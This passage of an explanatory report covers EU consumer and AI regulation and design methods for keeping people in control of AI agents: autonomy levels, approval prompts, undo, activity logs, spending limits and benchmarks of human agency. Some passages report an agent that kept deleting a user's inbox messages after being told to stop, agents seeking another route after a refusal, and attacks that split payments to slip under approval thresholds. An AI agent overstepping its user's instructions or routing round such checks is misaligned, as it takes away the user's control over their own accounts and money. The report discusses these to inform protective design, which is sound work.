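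The first household could also argue that the new assistant is a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act, because it changes what the speaker does and may create new ways to attack it. If that is correct, the manufacturer would have to meet the Act's requirements for the older speaker too. That would protect the household, but it would also give manufacturers a reason to close an old service without offering a replacement.

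### Cost, security and innovation

Long support costs small makers the most per device. Suppose keeping a speaker secure takes €300,000 a year however many the company sells. With 500,000 speakers in use, five years of updates cost €3 each. With 5,000, they cost €300 each, more than double the speaker's €120 price. Small makers can share some of this work by using common software that others also maintain. Without a support duty, the burden would fall on owners, who would have to use an insecure device or buy a new one.

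The European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because, it said, the compliance burden was heavier than expected. The delay is a reasonable response to missing standards, but people affected by automated decisions in hiring or education must wait 16 months longer for the protection of Article 14.

DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, urged the Commission in March to pause the Digital Fairness Act and enforce existing law first. It pointed out that the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board had found the evidence for the proposal not robust enough. Better enforcement would help with misleading updates and hidden subscription plans, which existing rules already cover, but it would not create a duty for agents to disclose commissions or ask before buying.

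*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that its proposals could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU. The figure may depend heavily on how the Commission valued an hour of someone's time, so it is a weak answer to the board's criticism.

Other critics think the proposal is too lenient. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that it leaves too much for users to do. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, who objects to "hiding an 'off' switch in the settings". Her group wants addictive features to stay off until the user explicitly agrees, and the evidence on defaults supports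 this position.

Makers also warn that running old services would be insecure, because ageing servers attract attackers. This is a good argument against an unlimited duty to run them, but none of the EU rules described here imposes one.

The argument that rules hold back innovation is strongest where they would interrupt useful functions. If a shop's AI assistant had to ask before every reorder of washing powder, people might stop reading the questions and miss a warning about a real conflict of interest. Lawmakers could exempt repeat orders of products the customer has already chosen, at a price the customer has set. The timetable may also be too tight. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes 12 months as short for redesigning so many online services. A longer transition for small companies would meet that objection without weakening the rules.

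## Design methods for keeping people in charge

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would let people choose when an agent must ask before buying something. That choice helps only if people read the question, and whether they do depends on how designers write it and how often the agent interrupts. Before writing the question, designers have to decide how much of the task the software should do.

### How much to automate

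Engineers long treated automation as a single scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At the fifth, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, it acts unless the person objects in time, and at the tenth, it ignores the person.

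Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages and let designers choose a level for each. For an assistant that manages a calendar, the choices might look like this:

| Stage | What the assistant does | Reasonable level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads invitations and e-mails | High, if the user accepts the loss of privacy, because reading changes nothing |
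| Analysing it | Notices that two meetings clash and works out travel times | High, if the user can see the clash |
| Deciding | Chooses which meeting to move | Low, because the choice depends on what matters to the user |
| Acting | Sends everyone the new time | Medium, with approval first, because other people will change their plans |

Parasuraman and colleagues judge each choice mainly by its effect on people: how much mental work remains, whether they still know what is going on, and whether they become complacent or lose skill. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action come second. An assistant that silently declines invitations saves its user work, but the user soon loses track of what it has turned down.

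Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to the user.

| User's role | What the calendar assistant does | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests a free time when asked | Makes every change |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the week and shares the work | Edits the plan or takes over any step |
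| Consultant | Leads the planning and asks which meetings matter most | States preferences, pauses the agent or requests changes |
| Approver | Rearranges the week, but asks before certain actions, such as cancelling on a client | Approves or refuses those actions |
| Observer | Rearranges everything | Reads a log and can switch the agent off |

Classifying assistants by the user's role can miss differences that the four stages capture. Two assistants may both treat the user as an approver, even though one offers three possible meeting times and the other only one. However, the stages do not show whether the user can take over halfway through. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, a collaborator can take over, while a consultant may only be able to message the agent.

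Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. Even a very capable agent can consult its user at every step. They propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates, and that developers renew the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings change. A calendar assistant that gained the ability to send e-mail, for example, would need a new certificate. If adopted, certification would tell buyers how independently an agent can act, which capability tests don't measure.

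A single level of autonomy rarely suits everything an assistant does. Ding and colleagues suggest delegating routine, low-risk, reversible tasks almost completely, and requiring explanation or consent for matters such as health. Reversibility is also a good basis for deciding when the assistant should ask for approval.

### Why too many approval steps fail

Suppose an assistant takes 100 actions a day and gets 2% of them wrong. Ten of the 100 are irreversible, such as sending a message. If mistakes are equally likely in reversible and irreversible actions, and no one checks the actions first, the assistant makes an average of one irreversible mistake every five days.

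| | Asks about all 100 actions | Asks about the 10 irreversible ones |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mistakes the user catches when asked | 20% | 80% |
| Irreversible mistakes that get through each day | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Reversible mistakes that get through each day | 1.44 | 1.8 |

The catch rates are invented. With these figures, asking less often cuts irreversible mistakes from about 58 a year to 15. More reversible mistakes get through, so the user needs a good way to undo them.

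The second design also relies on software to recognise irreversible actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement where some rules block dangerous actions, others allow low-risk ones, and all remaining actions go to the user. The software can sort actions wrongly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort a deliberately difficult set of software tools by their descriptions. In simulations of rules against whole categories of action, sorting errors let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped. If the assistant in the example overlooked 14% of its irreversible actions, about 0.06 irreversible mistakes a day would get through, still far below 0.16.

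Measurements suggest that a 20% catch rate is too high for someone who faces prompts all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At a 5% catch rate, the user in the example would let through 0.19 of the 0.2 irreversible mistakes.

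Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask users to approve a plan instead of each step, which reduces the number of questions and makes each one easier to understand.

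Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing most prompts with an automated check called auto mode. The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than someone protecting their own files. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same dangerous commands, and people stopped only six that it would have allowed, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the total to 943.

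Real cases are harder for the check than planted ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the check missed 17% of 52 actions where Claude had really gone beyond what its user wanted. In these misses, the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The check became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps. Users face fewer interruptions, but Anthropic now writes most of the rules for what counts as dangerous.

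Asking people for approval less often does not necessarily make them more careful. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request.

| Design | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
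| The user approves every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model reviews actions and refers some to the user | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user sets standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who set their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment does not contradict Anthropic's finding about long sessions. But it casts doubt on the 80% in the invented example, which holds only if people read the remaining prompts carefully.

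Yan assigned some people to the rules group without randomisation, and no participant risked their own money or messages. Some participants may just have wanted the insurance. All three groups felt about equally in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much protection people have.

The content of an approval prompt matters as well as its frequency. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make an action's effect clear. An ordinary-looking command can run a script whose contents the user never sees. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that prompts include a plain-language summary, the agent's reasons, and a way to change the action rather than just accept or refuse it. If the user doesn't answer, the agent should wait.

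Even a clear approval prompt can leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the prompt. For example, "Share your calendar with Sam" sounds harmless, but if the assistant copied a medical appointment into that calendar an hour earlier, sharing it could reveal the appointment to Sam.

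### Undo, activity logs and limits

Undo lets people correct a mistake they did not catch in advance. Claude Code edits files inside a project without asking, because programmers usually keep earlier versions and can review the changes. The same approach suits a calendar, where the assistant could move a private reminder without asking as long as the user can restore it.

An undo function has to work until the user notices the problem. Gemini's temporary copies on the Mac often disappear too soon. Designers can also make some irreversible actions briefly reversible by delaying them. Suppose six of the ten irreversible actions in the example are messages, and the assistant holds each one for ten minutes. Only the other four actions then need a prompt, and at the same 80% catch rate, they let through 0.016 irreversible mistakes a day. The delay protects against mistakes in the six messages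 only if the user checks them before they are sent.

An activity log helps people notice what an AI agent has done. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that the log highlight important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources the agent has used, since few people will read every line. It also suggests that permission prompts show whether the user can recover from an action.

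A log is more useful if it shows why something happened. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "data diary" for a video app that shows how a person's searches and skipped videos changed later recommendations. Sliders let the person change how much each type of data counts. Wu and colleagues interviewed 19 people about the design but did not test whether it led to better choices. A similar diary for the home could show someone that a lamp came on because of a schedule they set in May.

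Spending and access limits work even when nobody is watching. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks that split a payment into pieces too small to need approval. The attack always succeeded without a limit on total spending and never succeeded with one. Someone who lets an agent make purchases under €50 without asking could lose €490 through ten purchases of €49, while a weekly limit of €100 would cap the loss at €100.

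Limits on an agent's actions need to work outside the language model. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also found that an agent may look for another way to act after a refusal. An assistant whose account can only read a calendar cannot delete a meeting, however it interprets its instructions. But limits also block useful actions, so an agent with a €100 spending limit cannot rebook a stranded traveller on a €300 flight.

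### Interfaces that make people think first

Some designers slow people down on purpose. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of presenting AI advice with 199 people. One interface asked people to make their own decision before it showed the advice. Another made them wait for the advice, and a third showed it only on request. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away.

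The designs that most reduced over-reliance also received the worst ratings from users, which gives a company that depends on user satisfaction a reason to avoid them. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs may do less for those who most need help.

How much time pauses take depends on how often the designer uses them. A 30-second pause before each of 100 daily actions would take 50 minutes a day. Pausing before only ten actions would take five minutes, which may be acceptable for messages to clients but not for dimming a lamp.

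Designers can also make an AI's answers easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI across five studies. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. A calendar assistant could show two clashing meetings side by side, for example, instead of writing a paragraph about its reasoning.

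Watching an agent work has drawbacks. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research in which overseeing an agent helped people avoid manipulative web pages, but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

### HumanAgencyBench

An assistant's replies can also support or weaken a person's control. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours they consider supportive of human agency, the capacity to shape one's future deliberately, using 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model scored each answer by starting at ten points and deducting points for listed faults. The researchers then converted the average scores into percentages.

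| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an unusual preference, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement without a request to check it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a choice such as quitting a job to the user | 39.2% |
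| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall of any company's but lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models did not always improve. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored about 90% for social boundaries, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%.

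Models improved most clearly at asking clarifying questions. Twelve older models scored under 10%, while the newest ones tested, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. This is encouraging for agents, which often guess when they should ask. But Sturgeon and colleagues tested single chat replies, where a wrong guess does little harm, and did not test agents halfway through a task.

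The published results only cover models up to mid-2025, so they do not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores changed sharply between versions of Claude, so the newer models may not behave like the older ones.

The scores also depend on disputed judgements. An experienced user may prefer a good guess to a question, and some people want an AI companion. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3 agreed moderately with the average human score (0.58), and individual people agreed less with the average of the others (0.32). This supports using o3 as a judge, but it also shows that people agree little on what supports their agency. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the benchmark as a ranking or a target.

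### Designs people can use now

Mozilla added a page of AI controls to Firefox in February 2026. One switch, "Block AI enhancements", turns off the browser's generative AI features and stops Firefox from promoting them. It also applies to features that Mozilla adds later, so users don't have to search the settings after each update. This comes close to the strongest of the four meanings of "off". However, the switch controls only the browser, so someone who uses Google Search in Firefox still sees AI Overviews. Users also still depend on Mozilla to keep its promise.

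Android Authority's *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI* describes other products that let users choose whether to use AI. The search engine DuckDuckGo lets people turn its AI features off, and the note-taking app Obsidian leaves AI to optional add-ons. The article suggests that companies may come to charge for avoiding AI, as they now charge for avoiding advertisements. If so, people who cannot pay would have less control over their tools.

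Home Assistant protects more of the home because it runs on a computer the household owns. Schedules, links between devices and a fixed-command voice assistant can work without the internet. The household decides when to install updates and whether to add a language model, which can run locally on a powerful enough computer. But devices that accept commands only through their maker's server remain vulnerable, as owners of MyQ garage door openers discovered. The household also has to maintain the system and keep backups. One person often does this, so the others may now depend on a relative instead of a company.

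Matter, a standard maintained by an industry body called the Connectivity Standards Alliance, reduces both dependence on makers' servers and lock-in to one assistant. A Matter lamp takes commands over the home network, so a compatible controller can still operate it if the lamp's maker shuts down. The standard does not make the assistant itself run locally, so a voice command may still go to a distant server before it reaches the lamp. Makers can also keep special functions in their own apps, and they still supply the security updates.

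A physical switch works without a network or an assistant. But if it cuts the power to a connected bulb, the bulb loses its radio link and nobody can turn it back on by voice. With a connected switch and an ordinary bulb, people can use either the switch or the assistant. Physical controls must also override remote commands, which the thermostats in Colorado did not allow during the energy emergency. Someone who cannot reach the wall needs another direct control, such as a large wireless button beside the bed that works without the internet.

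### Does an approval button give meaningful control?

Philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set a stricter test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many people felt that having a human press a button was not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts of the situation.
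- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and can properly bear moral responsibility for the outcome.

Suppose a calendar assistant asks to move a meeting, and the user refuses because the client is ill and needs to rest. If the assistant then proposes a phone call with the client, it has obeyed the refusal but missed the reason for it. A bare yes-or-no button makes this failure likely because it gives the user no way to explain. The assistant would track the user's reasons better if it let the user edit the action or add a reason, and then applied that reason to later proposals.

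Tracing depends on what the person knew. A user who saw which meeting would move, who would receive the message and whether they could reverse the action can reasonably take responsibility for approving it. Someone who clicks "yes" on the sixtieth unexplained command of the day has formally authorised it without understanding it. A designer who knows that people catch few dangerous commands at that point could be more appropriate to hold responsible, because otherwise the button mainly shifts blame from the company to the user.

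Neither condition requires the user to approve every action. A user who sets a weekly spending limit, understands what it allows and can change it may meet the tracing condition better than one who approves each purchase out of habit. The limit does less to meet the tracking condition, because an agent can stay within it and still buy the wrong thing. The user therefore needs both a limit and an approval step for purchases that are hard to return.
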